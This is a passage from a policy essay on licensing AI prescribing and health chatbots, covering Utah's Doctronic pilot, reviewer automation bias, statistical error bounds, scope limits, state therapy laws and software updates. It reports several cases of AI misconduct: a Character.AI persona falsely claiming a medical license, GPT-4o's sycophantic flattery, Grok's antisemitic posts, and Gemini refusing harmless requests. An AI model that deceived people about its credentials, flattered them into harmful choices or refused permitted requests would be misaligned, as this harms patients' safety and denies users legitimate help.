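Doctronic's prescriptions are probably not independent of one another. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The AI may get all three right or all three wrong, depending on whether it has understood the patient's kidney disease. In the worst case, 250 prescriptions from 100 patients count as only 100 cases, and the bound goes back up to 3%. The cases are also spread thinly across drugs. With nine groups and about 190 drugs, 250 prescriptions per group would average 12 per drug, with probably hundreds for a common blood-pressure pill and none for some others.

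Early patients may also be unusual. People who try a prescribing app in its first months are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient, and perhaps better at describing their symptoms. Patients at a rural clinic that has lost its doctor would be a different group.

The system can change too. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. The state's office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in the data sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning would let the AI handle borderline cases that had gone to doctors, and its earlier clean record includes none of those cases. Michelle Mello warns of a similar problem in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026): vendors may make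 large changes to an accepted tool without facing the original level of scrutiny. A regulator would therefore need to repeat some supervision after an important update.

The final stage, where doctors check a sample, is weak at finding rare errors. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of which is seriously wrong, and a doctor checks 100 at random. The doctor would need about seven months to have an even chance of seeing a bad one. Sampling helps doctors notice when an agent has become much worse, but reports from patients and pharmacists will probably reveal rare, serious errors sooner.

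### Reviewers who agree too readily

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they would have reached the right answer without it, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

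Showing the reviewer the AI's reasons may not solve this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding images showing what the model had relied on did not significantly help.

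If reviewers catch only a fraction $s$ of serious errors, the upper bound rises to

$$\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

With reviewers like Dratsch's experienced radiologists, who were right about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, 500 apparently clean cases would give a bound of 1.3% instead of 0.6%. With reviewers like the least experienced radiologists, the bound would be 3%, the same as for 100 cases with perfect reviewers. Reading mammograms is very different from checking renewals, so these numbers only show how much the bound depends on the reviewer.

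Doctronic's reviewers don't seem to have been rubber-stamping in the first five months. They asked for more information on 9% of the recommended renewals and criticized the AI as too cautious, which takes some attention. The risk of rubber-stamping will grow as volume rises and as each reviewer sees a few thousand good recommendations in a row. The reviewers also have little to lose. In the Doctronic agreement, the state waives several rules on unprofessional conduct for doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber, although the office's FAQ says that licensing standards for the physicians named on AI prescriptions are "untouched".

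A regulator can measure reviewers' attention directly. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether the staff notice. Utah could likewise slip 30 bad recommendations into a batch of 250 and block them from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors approved 12 of the 30, $s$ would be 0.6. Doctors could also record their own decision before seeing the AI's, at least for a sample of cases. Some reviewers should question the patient themselves, since those who see only the AI's notes can't tell what it failed to ask.

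### Why a trainee needs fewer cases

The usual way of granting surgeons independence looks reckless by the rule of three. A surgeon who completes five proctored operations without a serious error could still have an error rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because $3/n$ is a poor approximation for so few cases.) Even a flawless record across all 850 operations of a surgical residency, which no resident achieves, would leave an upper bound of 0.35%.

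Hospitals can accept this because a new surgeon doesn't arrive as an unknown. Thousands of people have been through much the same training, and hospitals know roughly how they turned out. One simple way to model this knowledge is to treat it as $m$ clean cases that the hospital has already seen, which changes the bound to

$$\frac{3}{m+n}$$

If experience with earlier graduates is equivalent to 3,000 cases, ten clean operations lower the bound on this surgeon's error rate only very slightly below 0.1%. So the proctor is mainly checking that the surgeon is similar to earlier graduates, rather than measuring an error rate. A few operations can be enough for that, especially since a skilled observer learns far more from each one than whether it went cleanly, as Birkmeyer's raters did.

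For a new AI agent, $m$ is close to zero, but it could grow. If 20 renewal agents had each gone through supervision and regulators had followed their patients for years, the next agent might deserve some credit in advance, but only to the extent that it resembled the others. An agent built on a new base model might resemble them about as little as a foreign medical school with no graduates yet resembles an established one.

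Reviewers could also learn more from each case by rating the whole conversation, as Birkmeyer's surgeons rated a whole operation. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point, so the records should exist. If the agent accepted "I feel fine" from a patient with dangerously high readings, a doctor reading the conversation would learn something important, even if that renewal did no harm. But AI systems' abilities can be uneven, so handling one kind of case well may be weaker evidence that an agent can handle the next kind than it would be for a person.

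The simpler answer is to review more cases, which is easier for software because every clinic that uses the same version of an agent can contribute to one record. Forty clinics would need only 750 cases each to reach 30,000. At two minutes per review, that is 1,000 hours of doctors' time, or about half a year's work for one doctor. Careful review would take longer, but a company that expects to serve hundreds of thousands of patients could afford it. The Cicero act's provisional license would let a state require a set number of reviewed cases, but the act includes no suggested number.

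Instead of waiting for 30,000 reviewed cases, a regulator could limit how many patients the agent treats, much as some states issue permits for driverless cars in stages. After $n$ reviewed cases without a serious error, the agent might treat up to $n$ more patients without prior review, with follow-up on all of them. Even if the true error rate were at its upper bound of $3/n$, about three of those patients would suffer a serious error on average. If the follow-up found none, the allowance could double. An agent that started with 500 reviewed cases would need six doublings to pass 30,000. Surgeons have never needed such a rule because one surgeon can't treat 30,000 patients in the week after supervision ends.

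## Scope of practice for general-purpose systems

An agent's clean record under supervision covers only the kinds of cases it handled. Thirty thousand correct renewals of blood-pressure prescriptions are weak evidence of how well the same agent would treat depression. A license therefore needs a scope of practice. Human professionals have always relied heavily on their own judgment to stay within theirs.

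### How people keep to their limits

State law, hospital privileges and type ratings limit what surgeons and pilots may do, and hospitals and airlines enforce some of these limits in advance. A surgeon without privileges for esophageal surgery can't book an operating room for it, and an airline won't schedule a captain who is rated only for the 737 to fly an Airbus.

In much of medicine, though, nobody stops doctors from treating problems beyond their expertise. A family doctor is free to treat a patient's hand tremor herself, but she refers him to a neurologist because she can tell that it is beyond her. She can tell because she learned far more in training than she now practices. Dermatologists likewise spend time on surgical and psychiatric wards as students, and they can still recognize problems that they would never treat.

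### Limits built into software

Software can have firmer limits than these. The blood-pressure agent's prescribing tool could accept only the codes of 30 drugs, so that no patient could persuade the agent to prescribe another. Nolla's list of eight acne treatments could work the same way. A company can also withhold tools, such as one for ordering blood tests, or force a handover to a doctor, as the blood-pressure agent's chest-pain safeguard does.

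All of these controls are outside the base model, which will attempt almost any request. The model behind the renewal agent can also discuss a rash, a divorce or a tax return. The company can instruct it to keep to blood pressure, but instructions only make other answers less likely. It is much easier to limit an agent's actions than what it says. A prescribing tool can reject antidepressants, but it can't prevent the agent from telling a patient to stop taking one.

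A scope can limit an agent's topic, its actions, its setting or its degree of autonomy.

| Limit on | Example for the blood-pressure agent | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | High blood pressure in adults | Instructions and a filter on the conversation, neither of them fully reliable |
| Action | Renewing a prescription at its current dose | A prescribing tool that rejects anything else |
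| Setting | 11 named clinics | Credentials that work only at those clinics |
| Autonomy | No prior review, except for patients over 80 | A forced handover before the prescription goes out |

### The acne patient with a deep voice

A 34-year-old woman asks an acne app for treatment. Her skin was clear until three months ago. In her medical history, she adds that she has a lingering cold, which she says has made her voice deeper. In a woman, sudden acne and a deepening voice can be signs of an ovarian or adrenal tumor that produces male hormones. Such tumors are rare, and the patient has given a harmless explanation for her voice, but she needs to see a doctor soon.

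None of the built-in limits would help her. She is an adult with acne, and the cream is on the approved list. A filter for phrases such as "chest pain" would not flag a cold. The cream may even improve her skin, which would give her less reason to see anyone else.

To notice the problem, the agent needs medical knowledge that has little to do with acne. A program that only grades photographs of skin would miss it. A general-purpose model has probably learned about these tumors from its training text, but the company could undo this advantage by instructing the model to ignore anything unrelated to skin. Like a dermatologist, the agent should watch for a wide range of problems but treat only a narrow set of them. An examination for an acne license should therefore include many patients whose real problem isn't acne.

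Supervised practice is unlikely to test this. If one acne patient in 2,000 has something serious, the chance that the first 100 patients will include such a patient is only about 5%.

A cautious agent also sends doctors many patients who don't need them. Suppose it hands over 90% of the serious cases and wrongly hands over 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would send doctors 45 of the 50 serious cases and about 5,000 ordinary ones. A company that pays for those reviews might adjust the agent to hand over only 1% of ordinary patients. If it then caught only 60% of the serious cases, the doctors' work would fall by about four-fifths, but the number of seriously ill patients sent home with a cream would rise from five to 20. The regulator should set the minimum share of serious cases the agent must catch, because the company can save money by letting that share fall.

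### When handing over or advising goes wrong

Handing a case over isn't always safe. Suppose an agent may renew drugs but not stop them, and on a Friday evening a patient asks it to renew her clonidine, an older blood-pressure drug. She mentions feeling faint, so the agent correctly passes the case to a doctor, who reads it on Monday. Her pills run out on Saturday, and stopping clonidine suddenly can send blood pressure dangerously high. The agent followed its rules, but the effect was roughly the same as stopping the drug, which the rules forbid. A license that requires handovers should also set a deadline for a response, and perhaps allow a three-day supply in the meantime.

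Limits on an AI system's autonomy can fail because of how staff use it. A small hospital might use a system that is only allowed to give advice. If a nurse can't reach the on-call doctor at three in the morning and follows that advice, the system has in effect made the decision. The Cicero act's L1 is meant to cover advice that people rely on in place of their own judgment, but a company may not know when that happens. A regulator could check how often staff depart from the system's advice. If they haven't done so in 1,000 cases, it is hard to argue that the system only advises.

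### Why the license may have to name the setting

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman cites in his argument for local testing, is the best-known example of software that did worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Epic supplies electronic health records to hospitals, and hundreds of them used the model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that calculates a risk score from a patient's record. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

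Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of stays, one with sepsis and one without, it would give the stay with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

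The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have expected much better warnings than Michigan's patients got. The model is old and far simpler than an AI agent, so we can't use its results to estimate how much accuracy a current agent would lose when moved between hospitals. But they show that even data from 405,000 encounters can't replace a local test.

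Naming the clinics in a license isn't quite enough. Suppose nurses at a licensed clinic measure every patient's blood pressure, and then the clinic moves prescription renewals online and lets patients type in readings from home. The clinic is the same, but the agent now relies on cheap cuffs and patients' honesty. The license should also describe the patients, the source of the readings and the available backup, somewhat like the intended use in device law.

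### Where information becomes professional advice

These limits apply only to licensed agents. Many people ask a general chatbot about their health instead, and *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit et al., 2025) reports that tens of millions already use AI systems as companions, emotional support or stand-in therapists. Whether such a chatbot needs a license depends on whether it practices a profession or just gives information.

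Within three messages, a chatbot can go from providing information, as a leaflet on side effects does, to practicing medicine, as a doctor does when examining a patient and prescribing a drug. For example, a user might ask what lisinopril does, then say she has had a dry cough since she started taking it, then ask whether she should stop. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarizes an opinion piece arguing that the distinction between information and practice becomes hard to maintain once a system evaluates someone's circumstances and recommends an action. The piece proposes placing duties such as accuracy testing and record-keeping on the organizations that develop and deploy the AI, rather than licensing the algorithm.

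Finance has long used a similar distinction between impersonal and personal advice. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser as long as the advice stayed impersonal. A chatbot that tells a 58-year-old with $200,000 in savings whether to sell her shares is giving personal advice. In law, explaining how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice is information, while drafting one tenant's answer looks much more like a lawyer's work.

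Therapy is the hardest case because the treatment is conversation, and no prescription or court filing marks where it begins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* counts "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress as therapeutic communication. Nearly every chatbot offers that to an unhappy user. But the definition covers only interactions in "a clinical or professional setting", and it isn't obvious whether a late-night chat on a user's phone qualifies.

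A pending New York bill would bar companies from letting their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime for a person to give without a license, according to PPC Land. The bill covers law, medicine, psychology, architecture and several other professions. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, users could sue for actual damages, and telling them that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defense. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) describes the bill as holding chatbots that claim a license to the same standard as people who falsely claim one.

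The bill's text covers much more than impostors, though. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. This seems right, partly because the rule for people was never precise. Nobody prosecutes a neighbor for an opinion on a rash, so courts have had little reason to decide exactly when such an opinion counts as practicing medicine. A chatbot may give such opinions a million times a day, and its owner profits from them. The bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee in July 2026.

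States that regulate chatbots' advice may also face free-speech challenges. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey license to consult with patients there by telemedicine. The court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny. The ruling helps the states, but a chatbot company could reply that its product is more like a medical encyclopedia than a doctor.

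### Laws against implied licenses

Banning false claims to a license is easier than defining advice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's bans on misleading health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such titles, in advertising or in the product itself. It also bars AI from implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The professional boards enforce the law, so they have some authority over companies that hold no license.

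Pennsylvania had no such statute to use against Character.AI, so it relied on its ordinary Medical Practice Act. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he told it that he felt sad, empty and tired, it brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

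The state argues that the company itself is practicing medicine unlawfully, because it lets a character hold itself out as a licensed doctor in conversations with the public. Under the act, a court can order the company to stop without proof that anyone was injured. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health, a consultancy, published its midyear review, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites also gave a journalist false Pennsylvania license numbers.

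Character.AI could argue that its users know the characters are fictional, but that defense is weak when a user describes real symptoms and asks directly about a license. Even so, a win for Pennsylvania might do little to settle whether a chatbot can give medical advice without claiming a license. If Emilie had called itself a wellness guide and given the same answers, the state would have had to argue that the conversation itself was the practice of medicine.

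### Laws on AI therapy

A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, records and similar support, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406*, from the same year, bans AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots that disclose that they are software and protect users' private information, according to Quartz (2026).

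Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states. Together with Manatt Health's review, it shows how much the laws differ:

| State | Main rule in its 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Bans AI therapy chatbots and restricts therapists' own use of AI |
| Maine | Treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice |
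| Rhode Island | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may not let AI make independent decisions |
| Tennessee | Bans AI that represents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Vermont | Bans independent AI care, but lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that counts as a medical device |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these five states along with Illinois and Nevada. However, Becker's describes Tennessee's law as banning a claim, not the therapy itself. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

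Whether a law restricts a chatbot depends largely on how the company describes it. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Newsday reports that Earkick at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist. The company adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches, and later dropped it. Nevada's wording seems to forbid an app that psychologists designed and tested for depression, but not a general chatbot that wasn't designed for that purpose.

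### Would strict licensing push people to unlicensed chatbots?

Shumate and colleagues warn that if developers can escape oversight by selling a product as a wellness tool or companion, licensing laws may be ineffective and discourage the professionals most likely to use AI responsibly. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* adds that bans could block tools that expand access to treatment, and cites a randomized trial of a chatbot at Dartmouth. People who can't get a licensed service may instead ask whatever chatbot is on their phone.

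Whether this makes strict licensing harmful depends on how many people switch. Let $h_0$ be the rate of serious harm from agents under a lenient license, $h_1$ the lower rate under a strict one, and $h_u$ the rate from unlicensed chatbots. If the strict license drives away a fraction $x$ of users, total harm rises when

$$x > \frac{h_0-h_1}{h_u-h_1}$$

For example, if a strict license cuts the share of users harmed by licensed agents from 0.5% to 0.25%, and unlicensed chatbots harm 2% of their users, the license causes more harm than it prevents once more than about 14% of users switch to those chatbots. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many people moved to general chatbots after the Illinois ban. If general chatbots are as safe as licensed agents, switching does no harm, but the license also achieves little.

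The objection that strict licensing would send people to general chatbots is much weaker for prescriptions than for conversation. A general chatbot can't get a pharmacy to fill a prescription for blood-pressure pills, so few patients would turn to one if renewal agents were strictly licensed, although some might go without their pills. For therapy and general health advice, a general chatbot is often free and takes seconds to open, but it can also be dangerous. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

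States can also make the unlicensed option safer. Six of the eight chatbot laws in Manatt Health's review require operators to detect signs of self-harm or another mental health crisis and respond appropriately, for instance by referring the user to a crisis line. In the example above, cutting the harm from unlicensed chatbots to 1% would raise the break-even point from 14% to 33%. States can also offer something between a full license and a ban. Utah's disclosure rule and Vermont's exception for prescribed software both give therapy apps a legal way to operate, and Vermont's also keeps a professional involved.

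## Recurrent checks and software updates

A license describes an agent as it was when somebody examined it. The blood-pressure agent could keep its list of 30 drugs and 11 clinics for years while its software, its patients or medical knowledge changed. A regulator might check it again because time has passed or because the agent has changed. For people, these two reasons usually don't need to be separated. Surgeons get rusty and fall behind gradually, so it is reasonable to check them at regular intervals. Most checks on people are scheduled this way, though some follow a change, such as the new rating a pilot needs for a new type of aircraft. Software, however, can stay identical for five years or change twice in an afternoon.

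### Whether rechecking doctors works

Some of the best evidence on recurrent checks comes from a rule change that applied only to newly certified internists. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists much as the American Board of Surgery certifies surgeons, stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 1990. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 internists who first certified in 1991, and so had to requalify in 2001, with 974 who certified in 1989 and never had to requalify.

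The main measure was hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented. These rose in both groups, from about 37 or 38 to about 61 or 62 per 1,000 patients a year, and the requirement made no detectable difference. The margin of error ran from 1.7 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 1.9 more, so a large benefit is unlikely. However, annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to requalify, a saving of about 2.5%.

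*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, a smaller study by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues in the same issue of JAMA, looked at 105 internists at four Veterans Affairs medical centers. The 71 with time-limited certificates did no better than the 34 with lifelong ones on any of ten measures, such as screening for colorectal cancer. But the sample was small, and for blood pressure in patients with diabetes, the result is compatible with odds of good control anywhere from 31% lower to 40% higher.

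Some later studies are more favorable to recertification, but they tend to compare doctors who kept their certification with doctors who didn't. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* followed 1,260 internists from the 1991 group, of whom 786 had kept their certification 20 years later. On average, 58.4% of those doctors' diabetic patients got their twice-yearly blood sugar tests, against 54.4% for the doctors whose certification had lapsed. ABIM paid for the study. The study couldn't rule out other differences between the two groups. For example, a doctor who lets a certificate lapse may also be winding down a practice, or may be careless about routine tasks in general.

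Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Sixteen linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three linked it to worse ones, but the studies were too weak to establish whether recertification improves outcomes. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* quotes an estimated recertification cost of $23,607 per general internist over ten years, with a range from about $5,000 to $66,000.

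Specialty boards have been replacing big periodic exams with small, frequent tests, as Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) describe in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) gives doctors up to 30 open-book questions every three months, with immediate feedback, and passes or fails them after five years. ABIM (2025) announced that hospital patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations.

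Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* objects that the deaths happened in the two years before the doctors took the test, that only volunteers took it, and that three of the study's authors work for ABIM. It also questions whether one hospital doctor's knowledge could change the death rate that much.

Because of the timing, the test cannot have made these doctors better. That matters less if the purpose is to find weak doctors, because a test that identifies those whose patients were already dying more often would serve that purpose. A recurrent check can do little with an AI agent except find weaknesses. A doctor who gets a question wrong may read about it afterward, but an agent learns nothing from the test unless its company retrains it.

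### What pilots forget

When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, pilots lost practice at the same time. Fortune (2021) describes a study of incident reports that pilots linked to a lack of proficiency. There was one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight months, all about landings. Ten is a small number, and pilots may have been more willing to blame a lack of practice when the problem was widely discussed. But there were also far fewer flights, so the rate of these reports rose more than the count.

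In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away the automation one piece at a time. Only two of the pilots said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off. Even so, they had mostly kept their manual flying skills. The errors came when they had to work out for themselves where the aircraft was and what came next. Without the navigation computer, six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after breaking off a landing, and only one completed the whole exercise without any of the errors the researchers recorded.

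Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failure. When the airspeed readings were false, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off four or more times. Pilots who said they practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their recurrent training did no better than the rest.

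The rule that an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the last 90 days mainly exercises hand skills, which seem to last best and so to need regular practice least. However, Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a report on workshops with airline training managers, finds no scientific agreement on whether manual or mental skills fade faster. It says that a very experienced pilot who is rusty at handling the aircraft needs less than one full simulator session to recover.

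Proficiency checks cover emergencies, but pilots can learn to pass the check without learning to handle the emergency. In the FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022), an expert recalls that stall training was "often a scripted maneuver using limited and unrealistic scenarios". Pilots rehearsed it for the check ride and concentrated on holding their altitude, which can be dangerous in a real stall. An AI company could prepare its agent for the test far more thoroughly if the regulator used similar test cases every year.

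Medicine has some evidence on how long particular skills last. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at high-risk procedures declines between six and 18 months after training, and resuscitation skills between four and 12 months. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* found that emergency doctors who inserted fewer than three breathing tubes a year risked falling below the proficient standard. A knowledge test every few years would miss both problems. For people, the case for rechecking skills that fade, at intervals that suit each skill, is good, but the case for the general examinations that doctors actually take is weaker.

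### When the software stays the same

An AI system doesn't lose skill from lack of practice if nobody changes it. An agent that hasn't handled a case of dangerously high blood pressure for three years will do as well on the next one as it did on the last.

The agent's training data goes out of date faster than a doctor's knowledge, because doctors hear about new guidelines and drug recalls. In November 2017, the main American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The following summer, manufacturers began recalling batches of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because they were contaminated with a probable carcinogen. Neither fact would be in the training data of a model whose training ended in October 2017. The company could give the agent a tool for looking up current guidelines and recalls, but then the agent's safety would depend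 on somebody keeping that tool up to date.

Patients change too. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning software described earlier, because it was raising too many false alarms. The model's formula was the same as in January, but the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients.

Connected systems can change without anyone thinking of it as a change to the agent. If a laboratory switches the units it uses to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, a healthy result goes from about 1 to about 88. Most agents would probably notice that, but they might not notice if a clinic's new record software leaves the allergy field blank when nobody has asked the patient, instead of writing "not recorded" as the old software did.

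A scheduled check on a frozen system is therefore a check on its surroundings, and a year is far too long to wait for one after a drug recall. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, recommend reassessing clinical AI both at set intervals and after any material change to the system, its use, its patients, its vendor or its setting. This seems right, because scheduled reassessments catch slow changes that nobody noticed, and the others catch changes that somebody should have reported.

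### How long a fall in performance stays hidden

Between checks, a regulator would rely on monitoring. The quickest signals come from what the agent does in every case. In Utah, Doctronic's AI passed 28% of renewals to a doctor. Over 5,000 renewals, chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 1.2 percentage points, so a fall to 24% would stand out within days or weeks. But the regulator still wouldn't know the cause, which might be that the patients were healthier or that the agent had stopped asking about fainting.

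An agent's results can shift because the agent has changed or because the patients or their records have. One way to tell which is to run the agent every night on the same few hundred stored cases. If its answers to those cases stay the same, the shift probably comes from the patients or their records.

Finding actual harm takes much more data. The company needs a record of each decision, the information the agent had and which version of the agent made it. It also needs to know what happened to the patient afterward, and hospitals, pharmacies and insurers have that information. A company that sells renewals over the internet may know only that a customer didn't come back. Some harm also takes years to appear, as when a patient who stays on too low a dose feels fine until having a stroke.

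The wait for a rare error can be very long. Suppose an agent makes $n$ renewals a month, a new fault causes serious harm in a proportion $p$ of them, and someone traces and reports a share $d$ of those harms. The average wait for the first report, in months, is

$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,d}$$

With 20,000 renewals a month, harm to one patient in 10,000 and one harm in ten reported, this comes to five months.

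Noticing that an occasional error has become twice as common takes even longer. An analyst would need a period in which about ten reports would normally arrive, and could raise the alarm at 16. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time, and a true doubling would trigger the alarm 84% of the time. For the same agent, with one harm in ten reported, that period is 50 months. It would be five months if every harm were reported, or two weeks if the agent had 100 times as many patients and still only one harm in ten were reported. Regulators should therefore put at least as much effort into getting harms reported as into the statistics, and should pool reports across companies whose agents share a base model.

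### What an update can change

All of this assumes that the agent stays the same long enough to be measured. Most commercial software doesn't, and any part of a deployed system can change.

| Part | A change to the blood-pressure agent | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company moves to a newer model | The new model asks fewer follow-up questions |
| Instructions | A manager adds "keep conversations short" | Patients never get around to mentioning side effects |
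| Tools | The prescribing tool starts accepting combination pills | A patient gets a drug that she already takes separately |
| Data sources | Pharmacy records start arriving a day late | The agent misses a drug that the patient started yesterday |
| Safeguards | An engineer rewrites the chest-pain filter | "My chest feels tight" no longer reaches a doctor |

The best-documented case of an update going wrong is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

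The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that one cause was training that gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. The tests before release are more worrying for a regulator. None of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI said its automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

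The same fault could appear in a clinic. If a patient says he feels fine and would rather stop his blood-pressure pills, a model that has learned to please him might agree. It could still pass the same licensing examination, because it would know just as much medicine as before.

This kind of update was not unusual. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so a license that named only the model would have covered all of them.

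Later incidents came from other parts of the system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI traced this to outdated code around the model, including instructions that encouraged it to mirror users' posts, and said the model itself was not the cause. That August and September, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse, though the company had not meant to change them. Anthropic found three faults in the systems that run the models and admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

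Safeguards can also become too strict. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects users' complaints that an August 2026 update to Google's Gemini app made it refuse harmless requests, including a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The release notes mentioned no change to the filters. The complaints don't come from a controlled test, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened. A medical agent that began refusing in the same way could leave patients without their medication.

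### When another company owns the model

A company whose agent runs on another firm's base model may not know when something has changed. Model developers often let customers choose a fixed version, but they eventually retire old versions, and as the Claude faults showed, a fixed version can behave differently if the systems that run it change. The Cicero Institute's act wouldn't help much here, since it doesn't require version records for components the licensee can't access.

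Liu and Liu would deal with this through contracts. A hospital buying clinical AI should get advance notice of material changes, version histories, audit logs and evidence of how each version performs. It should also have the right to pause the system, go back to an earlier version where feasible, and leave the contract. Urgent security fixes would go through a faster process. If the hospital can't get essential terms, it should restrict its use of the system or decline it. Liu and Liu present these as proposals, not as rights that hospitals already have.

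A large hospital system could probably negotiate such terms with a startup. The startup would then have to get matching promises from the developer of its base model, which may have many thousands of other customers. A regulator has more leverage because it could refuse to license any medical agent unless the developer of its base model offers a fixed version and gives, say, a year's notice before retiring it. Developers who wanted medical customers would then have a reason to agree.

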